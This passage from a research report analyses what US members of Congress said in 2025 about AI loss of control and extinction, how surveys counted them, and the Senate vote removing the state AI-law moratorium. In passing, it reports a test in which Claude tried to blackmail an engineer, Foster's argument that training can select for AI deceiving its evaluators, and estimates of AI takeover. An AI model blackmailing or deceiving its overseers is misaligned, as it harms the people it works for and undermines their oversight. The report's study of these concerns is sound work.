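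We count the column as an own-voice claim, and it is the only clear one we found from Sanders in 2025. Most of the column is a list of questions that he said he would answer in a later report, and most of those questions commit him to less than a statement would. But he called the loss of human control "that extraordinary threat" in his own words, and asking how to stop it implies that he believes the threat exists. The column also qualifies as an extinction claim as defined earlier, because a humanity that had lost control of the planet to a machine would be powerless, presumably for good, although Sanders did not say that AI might kill everyone.

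A few days later, on December 8, Sanders gave nearly the same text as a speech in the Senate. According to the Congressional Record, he changed "a very real fear" to something that "some very knowledgeable people believe". He also dropped the question about stopping an extraordinary threat, and said instead that the issue "unfortunately, is not science fiction" and that some of the leading experts in AI were "thinking seriously about" it.

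These edits turned his own claim back into something closer to a report of other people's views. He or his staff may have reconsidered, or a Guardian editor may have strengthened the wording of the published version. In any case, the more cautious version came second, so Sanders did not move steadily from reporting other people's fear to asserting his own.

In both texts he raised the danger briefly near the start and returned to it at the end, after discussing billionaires, unemployment, surveillance, friendship with machines, data centers and robot soldiers. This placement made the danger easy to miss. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the speech at some length and covered billionaires and jobs, but did not mention human control of the planet.

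#### Data centers and the December 28 interview

On December 16 Sanders posted a video calling for a national moratorium on building data centers, the large facilities that companies use to train and run AI. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). The computing news site Tom's Hardware reported that he raised three points in the video, which were who was pushing AI, what it would do to the working class, and how many children were getting their emotional support from it. He said that a moratorium would give democracy "a chance to catch up". His reasons did not include a fear of losing control of AI, though someone with that fear might well support a moratorium because it would probably slow the development of more powerful systems.

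He made the same three points on December 28 in an episode of CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) entirely about AI, then added a fourth. He said Hinton thought that AI would soon be smarter than human beings, so the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept as people may have thought".

Sanders drew that conclusion himself rather than just reporting Hinton's opinion. But the remark is very mild, because a person can find a fear less outrageous than it used to seem and still think it will probably come to nothing. Sanders also gave no estimate of the risk. Hinton had been much plainer a few minutes earlier, when Tapper cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI takes over the world and Hinton confirmed that he really feared it.

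Tapper next asked about jobs. Sanders replied that the country should be "thinking seriously about" a moratorium on data centers, a softer position than in his video, where he had promised to push for one. He mentioned rising electric bills and asked what the "oligarchs" would do for people who had no work. When Tapper asked what else Congress should do, Sanders suggested studying the effect of AI on mental health. The interview did not return to his remark about science fiction, but Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI* opened with it and included it in the headline.

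Sanders changed how he talked about loss of control more than what he said he believed about it. In the summer he mentioned it only after a question about experts, but by December he was raising it himself, three times in four weeks. He also now cited Hinton instead of an unnamed expert he had talked to by phone. But he plainly asserted the danger only once, and he withdrew that wording within days. He did not recommend a policy in any of these statements on the grounds that AI might escape control. He seems to have been sincerely worried about that possibility, but more worried about billionaires and jobs, and content to let Hinton vouch for the larger danger. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported his call for a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026.

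### Murphy's post of November 13

Murphy's post is two sentences long and sounds more frightening than anything Sanders said. On November 13, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement. The company thought it highly likely that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic expected many more attackers, including people with less skill and money, to use the same techniques.

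*‘Wake the F Up. This Is Going to Destroy Us’* (Reed, 2025) quotes Murphy's response: "Guys wake the f up." He wrote that "this is going to destroy us", and "sooner than we think", unless the country made AI regulation a national priority "tomorrow".

He was speaking for himself, but it is unclear what he meant by "destroy us". "This" most naturally refers to the news he was reacting to, AI that can run cyberattacks. In the reported attack, hackers misused Anthropic's product against other people but did not lose control of it. Similar attacks on banks, chemical plants and government agencies could do enormous damage, and a senator could reasonably call that destruction without thinking about human extinction.

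"Us" probably meant Americans, as "we" did in his June line about destroying ourselves. The remedy in the November post was also national.

We classify Murphy's post as a very strongly worded warning of serious harm, and we don't count it as an extinction claim, though there is a reasonable case for doing so. Murphy might have meant AI in general, and "sooner than we think" suggests that he already expected something terrible and was only revising the date. He had also written in June that AI executives admitted they could not control their machines. Together, the two statements amount to something close to a prediction of catastrophe through loss of control. But Murphy did not connect them himself, and in his longer texts he consistently described other harms.

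Reed's headline left out the condition, which made Murphy's post sound more fatalistic. Murphy was demanding regulation, which makes sense only if he thought it could prevent the destruction.

Some security researchers doubted at the time that the attack was as sophisticated as Anthropic had claimed. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group said he refused to believe that attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. These doubts are relevant to whether Murphy overreacted, but not to what he feared. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, responded to the same news by recalling a state law he had promoted to make large AI companies evaluate their models for "catastrophic risk" or at least disclose their safety practices. Unlike Murphy, Wiener named the kind of danger he had in mind, but he is not included in the count because he is a state legislator.

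### The "skynet" post

Another remark that circulates as a sign of concern about superintelligence begins, "I'm not voting for the development of skynet and the rise of the machines." It is usually attributed to Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, but we have not confirmed from the original post that she wrote it or on which day. *If Anyone Builds It* lists it under the summer of 2025. The speaker refers to an upcoming vote on the state-law moratorium, so the remark almost certainly predates the moratorium's defeat that summer.

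If Greene wrote the remark, it passes the basic test, because she was a sitting member speaking outside a hearing. But it doesn't clearly express concern about superintelligence or extinction. According to the remark, Congress would bring about the rise of the machines by "destroying federalism for 10 years" and taking away the states' right to regulate AI. Its literal content is all about the division of power between Washington and the states. A conservative who expected AI to remain a useful and obedient tool could have made the same complaint with the same joke.

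We classify Greene's remark as a statement about states' rights, because under the rule for metaphors we go by literal content. She may well have been uneasy about where AI was heading. An opponent of the moratorium who cared only about federalism could have compared it to a power grab by Washington or a gift to big technology companies, but Greene chose a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. People also tend to care more about who may regulate a technology when they think it is dangerous. Still, we can't tell from the sentence whether she was thinking of killer machines, surveillance or unemployment.

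### Six House members and their quotations

Lists of legislators who worry about AI often include six House members: Democrats Bill Foster of Illinois, Ted Lieu of California, Don Beyer of Virginia, Brad Sherman of California and Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Their best-known quotations are often repeated without a date or venue, and this report counts only remarks for which both are known.

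| Member | The remark | Date and venue | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster | He has become "much more worried" about AI, because evolution often produces deceptive strategies. | Not established | His own worry that AI may deceive people |
| Lieu | AI could "destroy the world, literally". | Not established | An extinction claim, if the context supports it |
| Lieu | "We are now entering the era of AI agents." | July 2025, venue not established | No danger |
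| Beyer | Nobody can afford to ignore "thoughtful people, like Dr. Hinton" who worry about the end of humanity. | July 2024 or earlier | A reported claim that he takes seriously |
| Beyer | The race to be first in AI may be "the race to be the first to lose control". | Listed under summer 2025, venue not established | His own claim about loss of control |
| Sherman | A new species will surpass human intelligence, as our ancestors surpassed the Neanderthals. | Not established | An extinction claim by analogy |
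| Wasserman Schultz | Experts who helped create AI call it an existential threat, and "we might want to listen". | Not established | A reported claim with a mild endorsement |
| Moran | The country must invest in AI "interpretability and control systems". | July 2025 or later, venue not established | Support for research |

Beyer's remark about Hinton is too old for this report, which covers 2025. Beyer added that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster was worth worrying about, because things with those odds do happen. This argument is sensible, and it assumes very little about how likely the disaster is.

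Beyer's remark about losing control is the strongest candidate in the table. He said it was possible that the countries or companies racing to lead in AI were racing to lose control of it, and he did not attribute this to anyone else. *If Anyone Builds It* lists this remark and the one about Hinton in a single entry dated summer 2025. That date is wrong for one of the two, so we can't rely on it for the other. Beyer may also have said it in a hearing. We treat him as a probable case and leave him out of the confirmed count.

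Foster's remark would be valuable if someone could date it, because he gave a reason of his own. He is a physicist who programmed neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, at a national laboratory in the 1990s. He compared the evolution of AI algorithms with the evolution of living things, many of which survive by deceiving others. He presumably meant that training an AI system keeps whatever earns a high score, much as natural selection keeps whatever helps an organism survive, including deception. Training may therefore produce a system that fools the people scoring it if doing so earns a high score. This argument is more specific than any Sanders made in his own words in 2025.

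Sherman also said that the last time a higher intelligence arose on Earth, about 50,000 years ago, things "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals". The Neanderthals died out, so the analogy implies that humans could too, though he did not use the word "extinction". The remark would count as a claim in his own voice if he made it in 2025 outside a hearing.

Lieu's alarm probably peaked in 2023 and had eased a year later, so an undated remark about destroying the world could easily come from the earlier period. In the one remark in the table that we can date to July 2025, he describes AI agents as a new era and expresses no fear of them.

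Moran must have made this remark after President Trump released his AI action plan in July 2025, because he referred to the plan. He was discussing the oversight of AI systems that do AI research, which is the usual explanation of how superintelligence might arise. He wanted money for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and for ways to control such systems. He plainly understood the subject, but people can want safeguards without expecting a disaster, and he didn't say in this remark that anyone would lose control of AI.

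None of the eight remarks qualifies on the current evidence. The remarks with missing dates could still be from 2025, so this part of the count is probably too low. If evidence showed that their remarks were made in 2025 and outside hearings, Foster, Beyer, Sherman and perhaps Lieu could join Sanders on the list.

### Signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* and invited the public to sign it. This gave members of Congress an easy way to take a position without writing their own statement. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Signing would have committed a legislator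 to much more than a remark about science fiction would, because it meant endorsing a specific and drastic policy.

We found no evidence that any sitting member signed. We did not check the full list of signatories, so a House member could have signed without attracting attention.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the better-known members did not sign the statement. Sanders was the most likely signatory, but he did not mention it in his Guardian column, in his Senate speech or on television in December. When he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Axios called him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. That description would be hard to defend if another famous senator had signed a call for a prohibition eleven months earlier, although a reporter might distinguish a permanent ban from one that scientists and the public could lift.

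### What an interview can show

Murphy's post and the "skynet" remark are too ambiguous for us to know what either person feared. Interviews provide more context. Sanders told Gizmodo in the summer that he cared most about wages, and we can compare how he talked about two predictions in a single answer. If he had posted only "It may be able to control us", he would have seemed far more certain than he was.

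The December 28 program opened with clips that, out of context, all seemed to be about the same catastrophe. Hinton said that without a solution "we will be toast", Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican senator, asked "When are we going to wake up?", and Sanders said "This is not science fiction", though viewers could not tell what "this" was. Britt was there to discuss a bill to protect minors from chatbots, and she talked about suicide, depression and online sexual extortion. Sanders's line does not appear in CNN's transcript of his interview with Tapper, so the producers probably took the clip from another recording.

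The value of an interview also depends on the questions. After Sanders described the doomsday scenario to Gizmodo, the interviewer asked about his general outlook. Tapper had just talked to Hinton about the odds of an AI takeover, but when Sanders raised the subject, Tapper played a clip of Google's chief executive talking about jobs. Neither interviewer asked Sanders whether he believed such a scenario would happen.

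## How the concern was spread over parties and factions

Too few members pass the strict test for a tally of their parties to mean much. A wider, looser count might be more informative. *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) is the only count we found of belief in AGI and fear for humanity across all of Congress. It appeared on January 16 on LessWrong, a forum where many writers worry about the dangers of AI.

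zroe1, who writes under that pseudonym, concluded that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, with no clear difference between the parties, and that most of the members who feared for humanity were Democrats. The conclusion about Democrats is plausible, but most of the quotations behind it are too old for 2025, come from hearings, or have no date.

### The January 2026 survey

zroe1 had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, search the web for every sitting member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, then scored each member on three questions: how seriously the member took AGI ("AGI-pilled" is the slang in the post), how much the member worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove the member's views. The whole exercise cost about $300.

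The instructions to GPT-4o sensibly reserved the highest existential risk score for members who think AI endangers humanity, "not just the US", which should keep fear of China out of that score. On the China scale, 0 meant that China played no part in a member's views on AI, 50 meant that it was one motive among several, and 100 meant that it was the only motive.

A language model assigns a probability to each number it might write. zroe1 averaged the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, instead of taking the model's single answer. If GPT-4o gave a 60 percent chance to a score of 90 and a 40 percent chance to a score of 30, the member would get 66. This makes the scores steadier, but a 66 could mean either that the member is fairly worried or that GPT-4o's probabilities were split between high and low scores. Averaging also doesn't correct the score when the model misinterprets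 a statement.

zroe1 then plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Ballotpedia's *GovTrack's Political Spectrum & Legislative Leadership ranking* explains that GovTrack bases these ratings on which bills members cosponsor, and puts members with similar habits next to each other on a line from left to right. According to GovTrack's *2019 Report Cards*, the ratings fluctuate significantly and come without a margin of error. For this subject, the larger problem is that a single line has no obvious place for populists. Hawley's technology bills with Democrats such as Blumenthal probably pull him toward the middle, although nobody would call his speech to the national conservatives moderate.

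Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and zroe1 left them off the plots. Among the rest, there was no visible connection between ideology and taking AGI seriously. To zroe1, the plot for existential risk looked "mostly like noise", though Democrats made up most of the highest scorers. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only as a contest with China.

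zroe1 also thought that concern about existential risk might be higher at both ends of the spectrum than in the middle, but called the evidence too thin for rigorous analysis. A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* offered a duller explanation, which is that Congress has few moderates. Suppose that each wing has 160 members, that the middle has 60, and that 5 percent of every group is worried. The plot would then have eight worried members on the left, three in the middle and eight on the right. It would look like a U even though moderates worried exactly as often as everyone else. zroe1 agreed that this was reasonable and still suspected that the U was real, while admitting that this was only a personal opinion.

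### Recounting the names

zroe1 named 21 members as taking AGI seriously and gave a quotation or a short note for each. The list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, so an even split on AGI holds up in a simple recount.

The safety labels are split much less evenly between the parties. zroe1 called eleven of the 21 members "safety-pilled" (worried about the dangers of advanced AI) without serious reservation. Eight are Democrats: Blumenthal, Foster, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz, Lieu, Beyer, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda. Two are Republicans, Hawley and Moran, and the eleventh is Sanders. Three others got a weaker label: Murphy; Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican; and Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. Six of the seven who got no safety label are Republicans.

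Chance alone would rarely produce this split, since randomly assigning ten safety labels among ten Democrats and ten Republicans would give one party eight or more only about 2 percent of the time. The main worry is that the labels depend on which quotations Claude happened to find and how zroe1 read them.

The table shows which of the eleven members were labelled for remarks that pass the test for a 2025 statement. Each row after the first keeps only some of the members in the row above, except the last, which lists people zroe1 left out.

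| Step | Who drops out | Democrats left | Republicans left | Independents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list as taking AGI seriously | Nobody yet | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Labeled safety-minded | Murphy, Slotkin; Burlison, Crawford, Crenshaw, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Rounds, Westerman | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Remark not known to predate 2025 | Beyer, Blumenthal | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Remark not from a hearing | Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | 4 | 2 | 1 |
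| Date and venue both known | Foster, Lieu, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz; Moran | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remark about loss of control or extinction | Hawley | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Missing from the list altogether* | *Khanna, Moulton, Torres; Dunn, Greene, Dusty Johnson* | *(3 missing)* | *(3 missing)* | |

Only Sanders remains on the list, with his mild remark on CNN about science fiction. Murphy was excluded early because zroe1 thought he cared more about jobs and spiritual harm, which is a fair reading. He would be included again if we counted the sentence about control in his June essay.

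Senator Richard Blumenthal did say "The future is not science fiction or fantasy", but he said it at a hearing in July 2023. His office quoted it in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In his next sentence, according to the US Congress record, he recalled that several witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers within about two years. The remark therefore has the wrong year and venue, and the danger he went on to describe was biological rather than an AI system escaping control. zroe1 checked the quotations in the post, but confirming that Blumenthal said the words doesn't establish when he said them. Crenshaw's "maybe" is based on a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction from AI.

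Some labels also fit their quotations badly. Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that "maybe humankind would've been better off" if nobody had discovered AI, but that the cat was out of the bag and the question now was who would win. zroe1 labeled him "not necessarily" safety-minded. But his regret that humankind discovered AI at all is arguably closer to fear for humanity than anything in Hawley's quotation, in which he says that Americanism and "the transhumanist revolution" cannot coexist. Another reader could easily have swapped their labels, and each label matters a great deal because the safety-minded group includes only two Republicans.

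The missing names also affect the party balance. Republican Representatives Neal Dunn of Florida and Dusty Johnson sounded alarmed at the June 2025 hearing. Democrats Seth Moulton of Massachusetts and Ro Khanna of California asked there for international limits on AI and outside checks on safety standards. Adding these four and Greene to the safety-minded group shrinks the Democratic lead from 8 to 2 to 10 to 5. None of the five passes the strict test, because Greene's remark is about states' rights and the others spoke at a hearing. Still, zroe1 credited Tokuda and Krishnamoorthi for the same hearing, so leaving out Johnson and Dunn was inconsistent. Omitting Torres is odder, because he spoke there about the first country to reach superintelligence, and that remark should have been easy to find.

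Greene may be absent because she resigned from the House in early January 2026 and zroe1 surveyed current members. Claude may also have missed the "skynet" remark because it was a social media post. One commenter suggested using Grok, which has access to posts on X, to find such remarks.

zroe1 was candid about most of these problems and told the commenter who asked about calibration that the scores held "much more signal than noise". That may be true of all the scores together. A rough score can reveal a tendency among hundreds of members while being unreliable for any one of them, and the claim about worried Democrats rests on about ten people.

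### The factions

These members' reasons for worrying about AI explain more about them than their party does. We divide them into five groups, which are our own categories and not formal caucuses. A few members don't fit any group.

**Progressives and economic populists on the left.** Sanders and Murphy are the only two members who pass the test. Both start from a concern about the power of the technology companies, and came to the question of control through people they had met.

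Foster, Lieu and Beyer are Democrats with technical training. Foster is a physicist, Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford, and Beyer enrolled in a master's program in machine learning at George Mason University in his seventies. They tend to talk more about how AI systems behave than about who owns them. In an interview summarized in Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker*, Foster pointed to behavior in large language models "that looks like deceptive behavior". His remark that he had become much more worried apparently comes from the same interview rather than a hearing, but we haven't confirmed the year of the interview.

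Foster also discussed extinction risk on the For Humanity podcast, in an episode titled *The Congressman Who Gets AI Extinction Risk*. The title is the podcast's description of him, not a quotation. The date of this interview is also unconfirmed. If either interview is from 2025, he would probably be the first member of this group to join the count.

Lieu has a longer record on extinction than his undated quotations suggest. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), he signed the 2023 statement on extinction and said in June 2024 that he remained concerned. He and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, had sought a rule that a human must take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. That proposal fits with his demand in spring 2024 to know the specific harm before legislating. None of this shows what he said in 2025.

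zroe1 wrote of this group that "those who know the technology fear it". The evidence is that three of the most worried members have technical backgrounds, which tells us little unless we also count the technically trained members who aren't worried. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and is the best-known skeptic in the House.

Hawley and Greene are the clearest examples of concern on the populist right, and neither made a claim about loss of control or extinction. Hawley talked about truckers and the common man at a conference in September, although there was clearly an audience on the right for talk of human extinction. Other speakers there went much further than he did. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, accused AI developers of seeing humanity as a "biological 'bootloader'" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and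 then hands over to a larger one, so Miller meant that developers expected machines to replace people. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, compared AI to "a bottomless pit".

Members focused on China are the largest group on zroe1's list. They include Representatives Rick Crawford of Arkansas, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, Nancy Mace of South Carolina and Eric Burlison of Missouri, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, all Republicans. zroe1 also put Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, in this group. Torres belongs in it too.

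Mace said that if the country fell behind China in AI, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Losing to China could hardly make human extinction seem tame, so she either thought extinction too unlikely to consider or had not thought about it at all. Slotkin compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked how people should use it, who should use it, and under what rules. The comparison is serious, but her questions only make sense if someone remains in control of AI.

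At the June 2025 hearing, worries about safety gave way to talk about winning, which took up most of the session according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a member-by-member account by a writer who fears superintelligence. Dunn asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. After Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to reassure him, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". He then asked another witness which strategic mistakes Congress might make in a world with AGI, and the witness named weak export controls and overregulation.

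Moran raised the prospect of AI systems doing their own research and development. According to *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025), he also warned that it would be dangerous to let China get that capability. zroe1 labeled him safety-minded but noted his emphasis on China. We would put him in this group, which leaves Hawley as the only Republican among the eleven safety-minded members in another faction.

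Obernolte, one of the skeptics, made his remark about evil robots in April 2024, and we found no occasion in 2025 when he repeated it. In the same remark he said that AI could have "very consequential negative impacts". He was arguing that it would be "the wrong path" to require companies to get a federal license before they developed the most advanced models. IBM was also lobbying against licensing, and one of its executives had told senators that AI was not an existential risk, but that doesn't make Obernolte's view insincere or wrong.

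He entered 2025 having just helped lead the House task force on AI. All 24 members, including Beyer and Lieu, endorsed the 85 recommendations in its 253-page report. During 2025 he wanted one federal framework for AI in place of separate state laws. He disagreed with the worried members about which risks were real enough to legislate on, and thought the government should deal with definite harms before hypothetical ones. But if losing control of AI is possible at all, Congress might be too late to respond once the harm is definite.

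Sherman fits none of these groups. In a 2007 speech he called engineered intelligence potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons, and described intelligent computers helping people build even more intelligent ones. By mid-January 2026 he had held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing and recommended it. His concern is almost certainly sincere and long-standing, though he is not included in the 2025 count.

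| Member | Party and state | Faction | Kind of claim | In the 2025 count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Independent, Vermont | Progressive | Own-voice claim that humans may lose control of the planet | Yes |
| Murphy | Democrat, Connecticut | Economic populist | Reported claim about control, plainly endorsed | Yes, weakly |
| Foster | Democrat, Illinois | Technical training | Own worry about deceptive AI | Date missing |
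| Beyer | Democrat, Virginia | Technical training | Own-voice claim about loss of control | Date and venue missing |
| Lieu | Democrat, California | Technical training | Possible extinction claim | Date and venue missing |
| Sherman | Democrat, California | None | Extinction claim by analogy | Date and venue missing |
| Wasserman Schultz | Democrat, Florida | None | Reported claim, mildly endorsed | Date and venue missing |
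| Blumenthal | Democrat, Connecticut | None | Other serious harms | No |
| Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | Democrats, Illinois and Hawaii | Focused on China | Remarks about loss of control | No, hearing only |
| Hawley | Republican, Missouri | Populist right | Concentrated power and lost jobs | No |
| Greene | Republican, Georgia | Populist right | Metaphor, about states' rights | No |
| Moran | Republican, Texas | Focused on China | Support for research on control | No |
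| Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Burlison, Ricketts | Republicans | Focused on China | Race with China | No |
| Slotkin, Torres | Democrats, Michigan and New York | Focused on China | Race with China | No |
| Westerman | Republican, Arkansas | Focused on China | Regret about AI, then the race | No |
| Obernolte | Republican, California | Skeptic | Doubts about extreme scenarios | No |

The unconfirmed members in the table are all Democrats, so finding the missing dates would make the confirmed group more Democratic. Only an overlooked Republican statement could change that, and one may well exist because so many members are missing from zroe1's plots.

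Senator Mitt Romney of Utah, a Republican who had talked about existential danger, retired in January 2025. In 2024, he told Roll Call that the country had done nothing to restrict actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". He had proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent. Their plan covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. None of the other three is on zroe1's list. The comparison rests on so few people that Romney's retirement may explain part of the Democratic tilt in 2025.

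### Other counts

NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, from 2026, shows a much clearer partisan split. The writer sorted 256 members by hand as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. (Her party figures of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the opposite view.

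The NOTUS and zroe1 counts measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A Democrat can criticize AI over electricity bills without having heard of superintelligence, and a Republican can expect AGI soon and be eager to build it before China does. The counts are consistent if the parties disagree about how much to restrict AI but agree more often about how powerful it might become. NOTUS also made its count later, and Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told its reporter that much of the earlier bipartisanship had "ground to a halt".

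Unlike zroe1, the NOTUS writer emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Asking members corrects some mistakes, but it also lets their press offices soften the answer. The writer moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group, many after anxious messages from their staff. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a roundtable of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress ignored the challenges of AI. The writer moved him to the mixed group after he sent a statement that also praised the "tremendous innovation."

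The anonymous website OpenPolicyAI is much less useful. Its *All Politicians* table gives 34 senators the same score of 80 percent for AI governance, mostly with about 45 percent confidence. They include Sanders, Lindsey Graham and Tommy Tuberville, while the Republican leader, John Thune, has 100 percent. Identical scores for such different senators probably mean that the system used a default score when it found little evidence. The table is therefore not a reliable source for what a senator thinks.

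ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a global ban on superintelligence, reported briefing more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026 (ControlAI, 2026). On its website, it counts over 100 "members of Congress and staff" briefed since mid-2025, so the number of members is presumably smaller. A briefing shows that an office was willing to listen, though in some offices the member may not have attended.

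All these counts measure words, attitudes or meetings. We found no scorecard that rates members by their votes on superintelligence or extinction risk. One of zroe1's commenters, who had recently started working in politics, warned that a member can sincerely claim concern about an issue and still vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws that can serve as an excuse.

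## Votes in 2025

We found no recorded vote in either chamber in 2025 on superintelligence, loss of control or extinction risk. We checked official roll calls on that year's budget bill and accounts of the fight over state AI laws, but not every roll call of the year, so we can't rule one out. Searching by title wouldn't have settled the question, because a title may not show what a vote was about. The Clerk of the House lists one summer vote only as "Foxx of North Carolina Amendment", and a provision on advanced AI could easily be in a bill about something else.

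The closest Congress came to a vote on superintelligence or extinction was over the moratorium on state AI laws, a small part of a very large bill. The House passed the bill in May with the moratorium in it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) described the fight as a sign that concern about AI was bipartisan. That is a fair reading, but we can infer almost nothing from the 99 votes about who feared extinction.

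### The House budget bill

House Republicans put the moratorium in H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, alongside provisions on taxes, border security, defense, energy, the debt limit and Medicaid. According to the June 3 floor speech printed under Merkley's name, the moratorium appeared nearly 300 pages into the bill.

The House took up the bill as a package under House Resolution 436, printed in the Congressional Record as *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The resolution waived all points of order (procedural objections) against considering the bill. We found no separate House vote on the AI clause. A Republican who disliked the clause therefore had to decide whether to vote against the tax cuts as well.

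The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, while still in its May 21 session, with one member voting present. No Democrat voted for it, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025). According to Ballotpedia's *House passes One Big Beautiful Bill Act budget reconciliation bill 215-214* (2025), five Republicans did not vote yes: Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson voted no, Andy Harris voted present, and Andrew Garbarino and David Schweikert did not vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene is not among the five, so she voted for the bill, which included the moratorium.

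She objected to the moratorium clause only after voting for the bill. Given where the clause sat in the bill, she may not have known about it in May. But the bill passed by one vote, so it would have failed if she had voted no and everyone else had voted the same way. According to the "skynet" post attributed to her, she would not vote for the moratorium in future, but the Senate removed it before the bill came back to the House, so she never had to act on that refusal.

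The same process of elimination shows that Neal Dunn, Dusty Johnson and Nathaniel Moran, who all later showed some concern about advanced AI, voted yes. So did Jay Obernolte, the best-known skeptic in the House. We can't tell the worried Republicans from the skeptic by this vote, because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending and nearly all of their party supported it.

### The Senate deal and its collapse

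In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz led the effort to keep the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the moratorium's supporters and described it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

The House had proposed a flat ban, but Cruz's Senate committee used funding to put pressure on states. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the text that the committee released on June 5 linked the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband funding.

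Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years. The full text is in the Congressional Record. A state that accepted any of the $500 million could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI during that time. If it did so anyway, federal officials could take back grant money. The compromise made exceptions for two main groups of laws:

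- Laws that made it easier to build or use AI, for example by simplifying permits.
- Laws that applied to everybody and happened to cover AI too. The text gave examples, including laws on deceptive business practices, children's safety online, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Even these could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

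The list of examples, which includes children and performers but not catastrophic risk, shows what the negotiators thought they had to protect to win votes. A state law requiring developers to test their most advanced models for signs that the models might escape control would apply specifically to AI and impose new requirements on it. A state that took the money would therefore almost certainly have had to stop enforcing such a law.

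The deal seems to have had real support. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it had momentum until Blackburn pulled out and joined the Democrats. Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have passed easily and that President Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz had a motive to exaggerate, but if he was roughly right, many of the senators who voted to remove the moratorium would have accepted a shorter one a few hours earlier.

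Cruz blamed the deal's collapse on outside interests, including China's government, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and left-wing groups that he said wanted "woke AI". He did not mention anyone who opposed the deal because they feared superintelligence. Politicians often blame people their own side dislikes, so this omission is only weak evidence that those opponents played a small part.

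### The roll call

Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment, which would strike the moratorium. In a voice vote, senators call out "aye" or "no" together and the clerk records no names. Cruz said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead, and the amendment passed 99 to 1.

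Blumenthal, Hawley, Murphy and Sanders voted yes, as did Cruz, who had spent weeks defending the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote and did not speak in the short debate before it. The Record prints the debate under June 30 because the session ran through the night, but Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) gives the date of the vote as July 1.

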